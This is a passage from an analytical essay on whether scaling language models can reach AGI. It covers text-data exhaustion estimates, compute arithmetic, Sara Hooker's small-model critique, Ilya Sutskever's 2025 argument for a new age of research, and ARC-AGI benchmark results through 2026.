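The formula assumes that errors are independent and that no later token can repair them. Under those assumptions, if the per-token error rate e is 0.1 percent, a 10,000-token answer would succeed about once in 22,000 attempts. Reasoning models often get answers of that length right because they can notice and correct mistakes.

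His argument about data is stronger. He told Lex Fridman in 2024 that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second. That comes to about 10¹⁵ bytes, roughly 50 times as much as the text used to train a large language model. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, and people blind from birth learn to reason perfectly well, so the ratio is weak evidence that abstract thought requires more than text. It is a better reason to doubt that text alone can teach a robot to clear a table.

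### Running out of text

Even if text is the right thing to learn from, there may not be enough of it. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that developers would probably use up high-quality text before 2026. In the 2024 revision of their paper, *Will we run out of data?*, they put the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected training sets to reach that size between 2026 and 2032. Ilya Sutskever made the same point at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, comparing data to a fossil fuel and saying that there is only one internet.

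Chinchilla's rule gives a rough idea of the largest training run that the stock could support. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens suit a model with 15 trillion parameters, which would need

6 × (1.5 × 10¹³) × (3 × 10¹⁴) = 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP

The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the computers OpenAI is using at a site in Abilene will be able to pretrain a model with about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, and that the compute of the largest training systems grows about 3.55-fold a year. At that pace, developers would reach the limit set by the supply of text about a year and a half later, around 2028. They could delay this by reusing text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over the same data work almost as well as new data. Four times as many tokens would suit a model with four times as many parameters, so the compute limit would rise 16-fold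 and developers would reach it about two years later.

The date could be earlier or later. Developers who train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter will run short of text sooner, while those who spend much of their compute on RL will run short later, because RL doesn't use up web pages. Amodei told Patel in early 2026 that pretraining was still producing gains, so the shortage hadn't stopped progress by then.

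Synthetic data, which models write themselves, could extend the supply. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on unfiltered output from earlier models gradually lose the rarer parts of the original data. Checking the output changes this, because a program that keeps only correct solutions adds information that the model didn't reliably have. R1-Zero improved by learning from its own checked answers.

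Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". Their big world hypothesis holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its understanding of the world. This objection is weaker in fields where answers can be checked automatically. A computer can check a proof exactly, but a medical treatment or a business plan has to be tested in the real world. A shortage of human text therefore threatens mathematics and programming less than fields where answers are slow and expensive to get.

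Patel accepts Sutskever's comparison of text to fossil fuels but draws a more hopeful conclusion. He argues that civilisation was right to start with fossil fuels even though they will run out. This defends scaling only if developers have something else to scale by the time the text runs out.

### Small models that beat large ones

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that scale is already losing its value. She had earlier asked whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), because governments were starting to regulate models by their training compute. If compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, such rules will miss capable small models.

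In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she goes further, describing the relationship between training compute and performance as highly uncertain and rapidly changing. Her examples include Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B, which outperforms BLOOM despite having only 4.5 percent as many parameters. Aya came from the research lab that Hooker then led at Cohere. She also plots two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, and finds that small models systematically overtook much larger ones.

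Her examples look different when compared by compute. The table below estimates that compute by applying the formula C ≈ 6ND to the published size of each training set.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |

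Llama 3 8B has less than a twentieth of BLOOM's parameters, but Meta used almost twice as much compute to train it. Meta wanted a model that was cheap to run, so it kept the model small and trained it for a very long time. Hooker's evidence is therefore strong against using parameter count to measure scale, which Chinchilla had already discredited, but weaker against scaling compute.

The objection still has some force. Llama 3 8B beat Falcon 180B with about a fifth of the compute, seven months after Falcon's release, and better data probably explains much of that. But Mertens and colleagues found that technique matters most below the frontier, while compute matters most at it. Even if a small model catches up with last year's large one, a large model built with this year's methods could still be better.

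Dubach, a private investor, notes that technology companies are committing hundreds of billions of dollars to the view that Hooker is wrong. For them the question is whether the next large model will pay for itself before cheaper ones match it. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* accepts that scaling has clearly worked and that GPT-3's text was much better than GPT-2's. Even so, the next step may not be worth ten times the money.

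### Sutskever's new age of research

Sutskever did as much as anyone to drive the growth in scale, so people paid attention when he said in November 2025 that scale was no longer enough. He made the argument at length to Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*.

He was puzzled that models did very well on hard tests, while their economic effect at the time of the interview seemed far smaller than he would expect from those scores. He described a user asking a model to fix a bug in a program. The model apologises and introduces a second bug, and when the user points that out, it brings back the first.

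He offered two explanations. One is that RL may make models too narrowly focused. The other is that people have to choose what to train on in RL, whereas in pretraining they could use everything. He suspects that researchers unintentionally take inspiration from the benchmarks because they want a new model to look good on release day. He compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career.

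Sutskever sees the underlying weakness as that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction as much data as a model and knows much less, but understands what they know more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Sutskever takes this as proof that a better way of learning exists, though he allows that human neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which would make this way of learning harder to copy.

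Sutskever explored one possible ingredient, a value function, which estimates partway through a task how well things are going. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong and can learn from it without finishing the game. Sutskever suggested that emotions may play this role in people. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks. Sutskever expects value functions to make RL more efficient, but he didn't claim that they were the missing piece, because he thinks RL could do the same things more slowly without them.

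He gives several reasons not to rely on scale. Pretraining data is finite, and companies have moved on to scaling RL, which uses a lot of compute for a small amount of learning, so he asks whether this is the most productive use of the machines. Those machines are also already enormous. He said another hundredfold increase would certainly make a difference, but he doesn't believe it would transform everything. He thinks researchers will have to go back to trying many different ideas, as they did before 2020, "just with big computers".

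He also thinks that the success of pretraining gave people the wrong idea of the goal. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes him as saying that a human being is not an AGI, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning. He imagines a superintelligence as an extremely gifted 15-year-old who knows little at first but can learn any job by doing it.

Three days after the interview appeared, The Decoder updated *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) to include a post Sutskever had written on X. He wrote that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing. The Decoder described this as walking back his comments, but it is closer to a restatement, since he had already told Patel that a hundredfold increase would make a difference. Given the post, he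 cannot be read as saying that progress had stopped.

His account warrants caution. He runs Safe Superintelligence, which has less compute than its largest rivals and raises money on the promise of better ideas, and he declined to say what those ideas are. He has also changed his dates for these periods. *Is AI progress slowing down?* quotes him telling Reuters that the 2010s were the age of scaling, but a year later he told Patel that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research. The same essay argues that it was premature to declare scaling dead. His puzzle about economic impact has also become less striking since the interview, given the reported growth in Anthropic's revenue.

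Many researchers had reached a similar conclusion before him. In a survey the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76 percent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Most of them worked in universities, and the question left unclear whether RL and long reasoning count as current approaches. Experts have also tended to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still doing so substantially.

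Sutskever's clarification is hard to test because he doesn't name a task that scaled-up models will fail. Supporters of scaling have the same problem. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separate a weak version of the hypothesis, in which error falls as a power law, from a strong one, in which new abilities unexpectedly emerge. They argue that only the weak version is falsifiable, since the strong one doesn't predict which abilities will emerge or when. Setting a test in advance reduces this vagueness on both sides.

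### The ARC-AGI record

The researcher François Chollet designed such a test, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so a model can't succeed by remembering more text. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, has since added a harder version and then ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games that come without instructions, all of which people can solve.

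| Test | Early scores | Scores in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3: 0%; GPT-4o: 5% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 98% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Ordinary language models at its launch in March 2025: 0% | 95.0%, in OpenAI's own table |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Best model at its launch in March 2026: 0.50% | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it |

The claim that systems built on language models could not solve these puzzles was wrong. The first two tests are close to saturated, and the record on the third rose from almost nothing within six months. The 95.0 percent comes from OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra, so it deserves a little less trust than scores the foundation has checked itself.

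Pure scale doesn't explain the record on ARC-AGI-1, though. Between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4o in 2024, developers greatly enlarged their pretraining runs, and the score rose by 5 percentage points. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7 percent. With 172 times as much compute per puzzle, it reached 87.5 percent. OpenAI had also trained it on most of the public practice puzzles. Most of the gain therefore came with a new training method, and scaling inference compute added about 12 points more.

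Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose too fast for growth in training compute alone to explain. If compute grows fourfold a year, it only doubles in six months. Developers could also prepare for the new test once they had seen its public games, and Sutskever worries about this kind of preparation.

The two scores for GPT-6 Astra separate the model's contribution from the method's more cleanly. The ARC Prize Foundation published both in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and carries out its moves. With the foundation's standard harness, which it uses for like-for-like comparisons between companies, Astra scored 62.7 percent. With a second harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context, it scored 99.9 percent. The 37-point difference required no additional parameters, training data or training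 compute.

OpenAI says Astra saturates the test. The foundation says it isn't claiming Astra is AGI, and Marcus disputes that it is. Whether the results support the sufficiency claim depends partly on whether a harness counts as a known method. Defenders of the claim who include RL, long reasoning and memory software can point to a run of successes on ARC-AGI, but those who mean only the GPT-3 recipe have to explain why four years of scaling it up raised the score by only 5 points.
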